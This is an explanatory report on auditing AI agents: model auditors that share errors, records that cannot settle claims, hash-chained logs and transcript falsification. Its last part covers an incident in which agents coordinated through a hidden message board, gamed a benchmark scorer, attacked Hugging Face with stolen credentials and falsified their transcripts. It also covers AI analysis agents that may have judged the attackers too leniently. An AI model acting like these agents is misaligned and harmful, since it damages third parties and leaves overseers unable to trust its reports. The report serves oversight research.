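Choosing an auditor from a different model family is the usual advice, but in one test it made little difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

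The benefit is small because the accuracy of each reviewer also matters. For reviewers who miss different shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the shop's first auditor misses 10% of leaks. Using the correlations from *SynthAVE*, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, the options compare like this:

| Second auditor | Misses on its own | Both miss |
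|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 5.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 4.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 20% | 6.1% |

A model from a different family is therefore worth choosing if it is about as good as the alternative, but not if it is much worse. Vendors' names are also an imperfect guide to which models share errors. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families, and keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

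Changing the model also doesn't fix defects in the records. In *EAIR* (2026), auditing agents built on models from several vendors examined the same 100 sets of records from business workflows. In one group of runs that the researchers had labelled clean, the workflow had lost track of where its information came from, so every model reported problems. Text in the evidence can also influence any model that reads it.

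A deterministic check, a fixed program that compares records, avoids the language model's blind spots. The shop could match every address its agent gives out against the identity service's log. A caller's story would not affect the result, and anyone could rerun the program. But the program checks only what its author thought of, and it can share a data source with the agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company whose tool appeared to have stopped at an 8-megabyte limit on 74 of 3,413 public addresses. The fingerprint it computed for each of those was correct only for the part of the file it had read. A second program reading through the same tool would have confirmed the error.

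A person shares no software with the agent but may still find the same cases hard. Kohli estimates that ten human labellers are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same tasks. Kohli simulated the labellers by drawing at random from people's recorded answers to each item, so the simulated labellers have only the item in common. Their correlation therefore comes from the items' difficulty, much as Knight and Leveson suggested. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human majority also defined the correct answers.

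A person who reviews only the conversations on which two models disagree never sees the leaks that both missed. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's errors, so she also needs to review some of the conversations that both models passed.

Software can find a few shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model separately about two opposite claims, exactly one of which must be true. The shop could ask whether the agent checked the caller's identity before giving out an address, and then whether it gave out the address without checking. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. But if both wrongly answer yes to the first question and no to the second, their answers are consistent and the method misses the mistake.

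The shop should probably start with the log comparison, because it addresses the most serious kind of leak without relying on another model's judgement. A second model is more useful for conversations that fixed rules can't handle. The shop should choose one by testing both auditors on the same labelled transcripts and counting the leaks that both miss.

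## Claims that the available records cannot settle

A second model, a log comparison or a human reviewer can catch a leak only if some record shows it. If the harness never saved the conversation, or the identity service has deleted its log, even a complete review of the remaining records may give no grounds for a verdict.

An auditor can often predict, before opening any files, that the available records cannot settle a claim. To do so, she has to compare what the claim requires with what each record contains and who wrote it.

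### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when the claim's policy, scope, decision rule and records (with named writers) are fixed in advance and the auditor can obtain those records.

The decision rule has to come first because an operator who chose it after reading the records could choose one that the agent passes. For claims of the form "every action of this kind met the policy", Zhao's rule allows three verdicts:

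- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one covered action broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period.
- *Supported*: evidence shows that the records captured every covered action, and every one complied.
- *Undecidable*: neither condition holds. The auditor then names the record that would have settled the question.

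The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper on which Zhao also worked. In it, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list five things an auditor has to establish about an action: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if a policy depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can decide compliance from the log, however long it is. For example, if the shop's log lists every call to the order-lookup tool but not whose record the tool returned, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the agent looked up the right customer.

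### One claim and five sets of records

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical email agent and invented records. The agent's operator states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao narrows this to a claim that an auditor can check: in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

The policy requires each such email to have a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

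Three separate writers keep records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorisation server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of any email.

In state B, all three records match for one email. The agent's log lists a grant, the server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later with a matching hash. This email complied, but the claim about March remains unsupported until somebody has matched every other delivery to a grant.

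State C refutes the claim. On 6 March, the agent sent a document to a press address after its chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. The gateway recorded the delivery. The server's log is complete for the period in which anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains no grant covering this email.

The confirmation does not help the operator, because the policy requires a grant from a separate server and the confirmation is only an entry made by the agent's own interface. An Internet-Draft on agent identity, a working document of the body that develops internet standards, likewise states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The verdict on the March claim is therefore "contradicted", although the user may well have wanted to send the document.

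In state D, the agent's log of another email records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other records. The server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The auditor again finds no grant, but this time one may have existed. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) gives the general rule that "a missing record is not a record of absence". The auditor therefore reports the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, and reports the lost log as a separate problem.

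In state E, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server holds no matching grant for the fourth email, so it is a violation if the agent sent it. An auditor cannot determine whether the agent did so without another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

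### Why identical records rule out a verdict

A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. In one possible history of March, the agent sent two emails, both with valid grants. In another, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log would see the same two entries in both cases.

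A rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

This proof holds no matter who or what applies the rule, whether a pattern search, an experienced accountant or the most capable language model.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, turn the same idea into a definition of sufficient evidence. Let *R*(*h*) be the records that a history *h* leaves, and *c*(*h*) the truth about the claim in that history. The records are sufficient for the claim if, for every two possible histories,

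*R*(*h*₁) = *R*(*h*₂) implies *c*(*h*₁) = *c*(*h*₂)

Zhu and Chang studied simulated trades between buying and selling agents. One of their claims concerns the buyer's gain, which is roughly the buyer's private value for the goods minus the price. If the goods sell for $80, a buyer that valued them at $100 gains $20 and one that valued them at $85 gains $5, but the transcripts of the two sales can be identical word for word.

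Transcripts and outcomes together settled none of the 12 kinds of claim, and ordinary signed receipts also settled none. Records that included the private values settled six. The other six also needed details of the experiment's design, such as a list of the runs that should exist. Zhu and Chang chose both the claims and the types of record, so the count illustrates the definition but does not measure how often transcripts fail to settle claims elsewhere.

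### Refuting a claim and supporting it

Zhao derives further results from a model with explicit assumptions. In this model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records. It may omit actions but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

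Under these assumptions, one violation refutes the claim. If the records show an email that the claim covers, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it, the email is a violation in every history that fits the records.

If the auditor has only records that the audited party wrote, a sound rule can't return "supported" for the claim that the agent sent no email without a grant. Whatever the records contain, they would be the same if the agent had sent one more email without a grant and left it out. The auditor needs evidence that rules out the extra email, such as a record that somebody else writes and in which it would have appeared.

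An agent's own log alone also cannot establish that a person approved an email, because the agent could have written the same entry if nobody had. Even an independent record of the approval is not enough if it omits the recipient, because the person may have approved an email to somebody else.

The most doubtful assumption is that the audited party invents nothing, since a harness can easily write false entries. Dropping this assumption would not settle any of the unsettled claims, because it only adds to the histories that fit the records. It would weaken the refutation in state C. The gateway shows that the email left the firm, but the evidence that the agent sent it, rather than a person using the same account, comes from the agent's own log.

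Soundness is also a stricter standard than auditors normally apply. Reasonable assurance allows a small risk of error, so an auditor might accept a harness's log if tests had shown that it rarely loses entries. But she would need an independent record to measure how often entries are lost, and the rate of accidental losses is a poor guide to the rate of deliberate ones.

### Intact logs with missing entries

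Operators often offer a tamper-evident log as proof of what an agent did. The usual method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Here *H* is the hash function. If somebody edits an old entry, its hash changes and the later hashes no longer match. A digital signature shows whose key signed the log. Nian and colleagues rank signed records as the best protected, above hash chains and logs that only allow new entries.

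These methods protect the integrity of logged entries but do not establish that the log is complete. An email that was never logged has no hash to check. Therefore, in Zhao's model, no signature or hash chain on the audited party's own entries can justify "supported".

Checking a hash chain also cannot detect the loss of its latest entries, because none of the remaining hashes depends on them. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, demonstrated this with a system that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and writes each decision to a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, then crashed it in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that a client had already received, seven in total, and every chain still verified.

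Shaw gives the example of a $450 refund. The system authorises it, the agent pays it, and a crash destroys the record. An auditor would find no authorisation and no sign that a record was missing. Someone outside the company who kept a copy of the latest hash could detect the loss, but not an event that was never logged.

When the database confirmed only writes that were safely on disk, the log included every decision that a client had received in 70 runs covering 13 kinds of failure. But it also contained decisions on 287 requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 decisions reached the client after its two-second deadline. A log entry showing that the system allowed a refund therefore does not prove that the agent paid it.

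A valid signature can also cover only part of what matters. If the verification tool that seems to have stopped at 8 megabytes had signed its fingerprints, every signature would have been valid. *CATP* (2026) describes two different actions that share the same 200-character summary, so a person who approves the summary can't tell which action she is approving. In the tests, a check of the signature alone accepted a receipt that the testers had re-signed after changing a field the summary did not display.

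### What readers notice

The proof shows that some gaps are invisible to any reader. Readers also miss many alterations that do leave traces. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five coding harnesses on 14 software tasks, with models from three vendors. Three language models and a panel of people then answered questions about the runs, given the harness's transcript, the output of a failing test from before the run, and the final code changes.

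The models correctly named the software fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of the main set of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

They were much worse at noticing false records. Dai and colleagues copied 115 transcripts and changed one passage in each copy, by removing it, rewriting it or inventing it. The changes were subtle. Even with the original alongside, a strong model could not pick out the altered copies more often than chance. Each reader received one version at a time:

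| Reader | Altered transcripts flagged | Clean transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Dai and colleagues consider Claude the best model for reading transcripts, but it detected only half of the alterations. Gemini detected more because it flagged far more transcripts, both altered and unaltered. If 1% of transcripts were altered, about 9% of Claude's flags and about 2% of Gemini's would be correct.

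The models were particularly bad at detecting omissions. In another test, Dai and colleagues made a harness leave one of the model's replies out of each of 14 transcripts, and asked Claude and DeepSeek whether each transcript was a faithful account. Claude called 7 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest transcripts. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones, so the answers of both models were almost no use for telling altered transcripts from honest ones.

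A third group of 14 transcripts contained an invented sentence. Claude flagged all 14 when asked whether they were faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. A reader who isn't looking for falsification may repeat it as genuine.

All three models also overrated their evidence. The share of cited passages that they classed as based on something beyond the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the true share.

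Some transcripts were incomplete although nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and did not save the reply or the rejection. It dropped replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, but the transcripts still looked complete.

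Dai and colleagues also used a language model to review the code of 16 agent frameworks. In all 16, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only the harness's own log. A model from another vendor also found no framework with an independently checkable record.

### What a second record changes

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, regardless of what it logs. Dai and colleagues recorded both activities with software outside the harness's control. The resulting ledger contains every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed.

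Ordinary code then checks the ledger and the transcript against each other, much as a financial auditor tests completeness and occurrence. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the transcript, while one found only in the transcript was invented or rewritten.

This comparison detected all 28 transcripts that Dai and colleagues had deliberately falsified. They had set up a harness to falsify the transcripts as it ran, 14 by leaving out material and 14 by inventing it. They had also given the harness a hash chain, which verified on all 28 transcripts and so did not reveal the falsification.

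The most convincing test used rules that the researchers had fixed before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered transcripts and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. No false alarms in 84 clean transcripts is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3.5%.

In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean transcripts. Most of these false alarms occurred because harnesses do not send the last tool output of a run back to the model, so it never appears in the ledger's record of messages. With further exemptions, one false alarm remained. An operator who adopts a new harness will probably need to add some exemptions too.

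Giving the models the ledger along with the transcript did not make them better at naming the fault. Their success rates in the main set of runs changed by two percentage points or less. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the ledger helped the models notice alterations. The measured benefit came from comparing the two records mechanically.

The recorder's position also matters. In 14 runs, a harness was set to tell the model that a failed test had passed and to write the same false result in the transcript. The ledger's copy of the model's messages then contained the false result too. But the recorder on the other side of the harness logged the test program's exit code, which indicates success or failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test failed.

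An attacker who knew the rules found one gap in the comparison, which accepted an invented passage if it repeated a sentence from elsewhere in the run. All 35 attempts to exploit this succeeded. A stricter version, which lets each ledger sentence match only one transcript sentence, stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean transcripts from one harness.

### Who can keep the second record

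A second record is useful only if it is kept by someone independent of whoever might falsify the first. In *Hearsay*, the ledger belonged to the operator, who could in principle have rewritten it along with the transcripts. Dai and colleagues therefore compared the ledger with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. But a provider's copy covers only what the model received and wrote, not what the agent's tools did.

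*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls should keep the record. Each service signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. An agent that hides an email from its own log can't stop the mail service from issuing a receipt. However, Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to take part, and that a service could collude with the operator.

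Counting helps reveal missing records, but only on channels that someone monitors. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a recorder that numbers the entries on each channel, so an auditor who finds entry 41 followed by entry 43 knows that one is missing. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, compares receipts with the activity counters of the system that holds the data. If the shop's customer database counted 500 lookups and the agent's records show 497, three lookups are unexplained.

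The company that runs the shop's chat window could keep a second log. It would contain every reply that customers received in the chat window, including those in conversations that the harness failed to save. The shop could then compare those replies with the identity service's log too, though it would still miss an address that the agent sent by email.

### Claims that no log can settle

Even with all three logs complete, the auditor in Zhao's case could not establish what the approver understood. The server's log shows that somebody signed in to the account and approved a recipient and a file, but not whether the approver opened the file or knew that the address belonged to a journalist.

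Requiring a separate approval for every email would not settle what the approver understood on 6 March, and Zhao warns that it may encourage automation bias. The auditor could interview the approver, but that would provide only enquiry evidence. The auditor could also plant faulty requests and count how many the approver rejects, but this would measure only how attentive the approver usually is.

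Logs also can't show that every action was recorded in at least one of them. Shaw cites an Internet-Draft which notes that "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action left a record. The evidence has to come from how the system is built. For the runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues confined the harness to a network whose only exit led through the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. An auditor can test such a barrier directly, but the result covers only the routes she tries.

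Other claims depend on whether the recorded facts were true. If a simulated buyer's stated value is false but consistent throughout, Zhu and Chang's system will verify every calculation based on it.

A transcript may contain every word the agent wrote and still not show whether the agent followed a policy such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer", because no field records whether a stranger could work out who the customer is. Nian and colleagues leave such policies outside their framework, which covers only rules that a program can check. A person or a language model can still judge the text, but the reliability of the verdict then depends on that judge's error rate.

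### What independent records cost

The added delay and storage look modest for most uses. Nian and colleagues report that checking each tool call and signing a record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Zhu and Chang's receipts took up 9.9 kilobytes per trade. Dai and colleagues' ledger required at least 1.08 times as much storage as the transcripts it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the format they used.

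Waiting for every record to reach the disk takes longer. In Shaw's system, writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision, and a laptop could sustain about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation. That would be plenty for the shop, since ten tool calls in each of 20,000 monthly conversations average one call every 13 seconds.

Recorder failures cause the larger operational problem. Shaw's system does not make a decision that it can't record, and under most of the faults it rejected between a fifth and a quarter of the requests in a run. The operator then has to choose between an agent that stops working and one that continues but notes that a decision is missing from the record.

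Privacy risk is probably the hardest drawback of auditing to reduce. A second log of customer conversations gives addresses another place to leak from, and Nian and colleagues note that detailed audit records can conflict with laws that require companies to minimise personal data. In Zhu and Chang's market, the auditor has to see the buyer's private valuation, which the marketplace may want to hide from the seller. Encryption stops people without the key from reading the data, but somebody still has to decide who holds the key and when to delete the data.

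The mail gateway can store a hash of a file instead of the file itself and still show which file the agent sent. But a hash doesn't hide a short value, such as a price, because anyone can hash every plausible value and look for a match. Zhu and Chang prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each hash.

Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs. This reduces the exposure but also limits what later audits can check. If the shop keeps only hashes of the addresses its agent gave out, an auditor can check them against the addresses on file, but she can't tell whether the agent identified a customer by describing the customer's house. The shop therefore has to decide which claims it may need to prove before it chooses what to keep.

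## An investigation done largely by AI: the Hugging Face incident

Even when good records are kept, there may be too many for people to read. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company. OpenAI still had most of the relevant transcripts, but a language model did nearly all the reading.

The attack grew out of a test in early July, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they discovered they could leave each other messages in the cache of a software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, mostly to work out how to cheat, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.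 Most of the attackers were trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, a week after the attack and four days after Hugging Face made it public.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their analysis agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and almost all the others had run on an internal research model.

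### From raw records to published statements

OpenAI selected the transcripts. For the first two visits, it searched for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems, and supplied about 285. For the third visit, it used a simpler rule and selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned a message on the board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, and the total including the earlier ones was about 1,300. Many were millions of tokens long.

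OpenAI also supplied a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries. More than a million of these were fragments of some 5,900 files that agents had split up to share. Roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages.

GPT-5.6 Sol then classified the transcripts in 12 sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, it went through all the transcripts piece by piece, listing the relevant passages, explaining them and rating their importance from 1 to 5. Filters that stop the model from helping hackers interfered with the work at first, so OpenAI had to provide access without them.

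For each sweep, an analysis agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a summary of its conclusions and the most notable cases. It often had a tree of sub-agents working under it.

The human investigators checked the results only after that. They read the summaries and compared what they could with the transcripts. They also read many board messages and parts of transcripts themselves, though an analysis agent had usually picked those parts.

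In one published example, the investigators checked whether any agent had tried to warn a human about the attack. The sweep of all the transcripts returned ten possible cases. Follow-up narrowed these to between three and six in which an agent had at least considered warning someone, but no agent had done so.

The investigators' understanding changed a good deal as OpenAI gave them more data:

| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | State of knowledge at the end |
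|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 280 | 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Types of message and the agents' ethical reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The large joint projects, the agent that coordinated many of them, and the falsified transcripts |

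### Checks on coverage and timing

The investigators used the board as a second record to check whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, and an analysis agent searched every transcript for the action that had written each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the likely agent but not the action, mostly because part of that agent's transcript was missing. It could not trace the last message to any agent.

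Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts show a bit over 90% of it. The first figure slightly overstates what a sample of this size supports, since the 95% interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. But this kind of machine work is relatively easy to trust, because a person can confirm a match by looking up the cited action and comparing it with the message.

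An earlier version of the same test had exposed a serious gap in the investigators' transcripts. During the second visit, 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of them to an author in the 285 transcripts they then had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators back to work with a fuller set. Without this test, the final report might have been based on the incomplete set.

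The test can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because such an agent would have written none of the sampled messages. OpenAI's last and largest selection would also have left out that agent's transcript, though the earlier search for signs of the break-in might have found it. The investigators found agents exchanging files through other services, but the investigators' scans suggested that these exchanges were a small part of the total.

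The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of other actions by interpolating between these moments. They tested the method by hiding each of about 139,000 known times in turn and estimating it from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time.

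That test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and a time is easier to estimate when a known one is close. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. So the investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten known times among them were right to within seconds, and the ten interpolated times were right to within a few minutes. Ten interpolated times are too few to rule out occasional large errors, and Wijk and colleagues warn that some times may be off by hours.

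### What the analysis agents got wrong

One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent told to look for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up, though it also found some real conflicts between the attacking agents.

The sweeps missed important behaviour too. An early sweep for deception did not detect that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators discovered this only in follow-up work during their last visit, and then added a sweep for tampering. That sweep found 96 transcripts with successful falsifications but missed several others, including one by the agent that had founded the message board.

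Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. A strict sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, with looser criteria that included some tampering with the scorer, were around 50%.

The most telling mistake concerned an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, labelling it a harmless diagnostic test. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and Wijk and colleagues call the account "substantially misleading". When they asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the original account might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the board, meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans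 can’t fight AI with AI*, compares this to excusing a bank robber because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

The human investigators also misread the evidence. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept turning up in messages, was a stage of some joint project. It was part of the names of two agents, one that had founded the board and another that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Greenblatt wrote on X that the team reached a decent understanding of many such central facts only on the final day.

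### Why the output was hard to check

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports. At three minutes a page, one person would need more than 50 hours to read them, not counting time spent on the transcripts. The reports were often hard to follow and often did not highlight the most important findings, so the investigators could not safely read only the opening of each.

Checking a claim took more work than reading it, because board messages consist mostly of abbreviations and agents' pseudonyms, and a line of an agent's reasoning may make sense only to someone who knows what the agent had been doing for the previous few hours. A person can look up a quotation quickly, but may have to read much of a very long transcript to judge whether a summary describes that quotation fairly.

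The spot checks were also not a random sample of the agents' work, because analysis agents had usually chosen the passages that people read. A summary could therefore quote one passage accurately and leave out another that changed its meaning. The investigators reduced this problem by reading some randomly selected passages, but they could cover only a tiny part of the material that way.

The investigators acknowledge that humans did little or no checking of some published numbers. One table lists the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 of which were labelled as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. The team did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, sorted messages by project at the last minute, and nobody checked how much of the surrounding context it had received.

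Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had, and the length of the transcripts supports this. Albergotti puts it at about 10,000 typical novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read everything, and a team of a hundred would need about five months.

### Error, point of view and deception

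The missed data and invented differences look like honest errors, which clearer prompts, repeat runs and tests with known answers can reduce. The investigators got somewhat better results by changing their prompts, but they still believe that a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues also often saw GPT-5.6 Sol adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They worry that the summaries are too charitable about the attackers' reasoning and deceptions, or make the attack look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Repeat runs do little to correct a systematic bias like this. The second review of the malicious change was more lenient than the first.

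The analysis agents could also have lied. The investigators noticed no specific case of this, but they aren't confident that they would have detected one. They had some reason for concern, because other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had just spent days cooperating with fellow agents in activity they knew was unwanted. Reading about that cooperation might also have made an analysis agent more inclined to join in. Sloan points out in *Digital pantograph* that a sneaky model could read all 1.2 million messages and report that it had found nothing wrong.

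Greenblatt says the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage. The report supports him to some extent, because the analysis agents found much that reflected badly on the attackers, some of which were copies of the agents' own model. That makes a wholesale cover-up unlikely, though an agent could still have left out a few of the worst cases.

Both models named in the published methods come from OpenAI. An auditor from another developer would have been a useful check on leniency and collusion, even if models from different families make many of the same errors.

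These doubts affect some findings much more than others. The number of messages comes mostly from ordinary code that sorted entries by their format, so it depends little on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The weakest main finding is probably that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from humans. It rests on sweeps that found few cases, but they would also have found few if the analysis agent had overlooked, excused or concealed evidence. Wijk and colleagues say their scans cannot rule out clearer examples.

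The finding that no agent warned a human is also negative, but it is more reliable. An analysis agent biased toward protecting the attackers would have had a strong reason to report any warning it found, though it could still have missed one.

Sloan also objects that a model given a set of questions will answer them, whereas a person who reads the documents also comes up with new ones. The falsified transcripts partly support this objection, since nobody had asked about them specifically and the general question about deception did not reveal them. But the investigators eventually found them by following up on what the agents had reported.

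### Records that the agents had altered

About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified tool calls, in which the command or result shown differs from what really happened. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The 7% is a minimum because the sweep missed some cases.

All the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but more careful tampering might leave no trace. They argue that going from crude tests to tampering that hides all evidence of itself is a large step, and that they would have expected to see something in between. This seems reasonable for the period up to 13 July. But agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems between then and 19 July, and OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. The investigators think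 it unlikely that agents had altered the board, because every attempt they saw to edit or delete messages had failed and agents had little reason to try.

Most transcripts also lack a small part of the agent's activity, often because the system had reset the agent's working environment. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. They could compare the messages in the transcripts with the board, but for most other actions they had only OpenAI's record.

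### OpenAI's terms and the critics

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the repository and erased its old messages.

The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. METR had wanted a much broader scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call for a broader inquiry.

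The investigators also could not run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. After the first visit, they proposed collecting a broader set of records, but OpenAI preferred to keep using the existing ones because assembling more would take substantial time. OpenAI provided most of what they needed two weeks later, after the test on sampled messages had shown how much was missing.

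OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI.

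The investigators took no payment apart from the credits. But METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues write that they knew publishing an investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This concern influenced some judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. That influence is relevant to judging the report's tone. The investigators also praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and for letting them return twice, which greatly improved the report.

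OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Forlini notes that it omits the exact prompt the agents received. The outside investigators had not seen this account in advance, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

Albergotti blames too few people and too little time for METR's reliance on AI. More people could not have replaced the analysis agents within a few weeks, but they could have checked many more of the agents' claims. In *OpenAI models went rogue. We urgently need a better 'hugging face' investigation*, Arnold and Llerena call for an agency capable of full investigations into AI incidents. If it had legal powers, such an agency could set its own scope and demand records, which would deal with most of the access problems. But it would have just as much text to get through and would probably need AI to read it.

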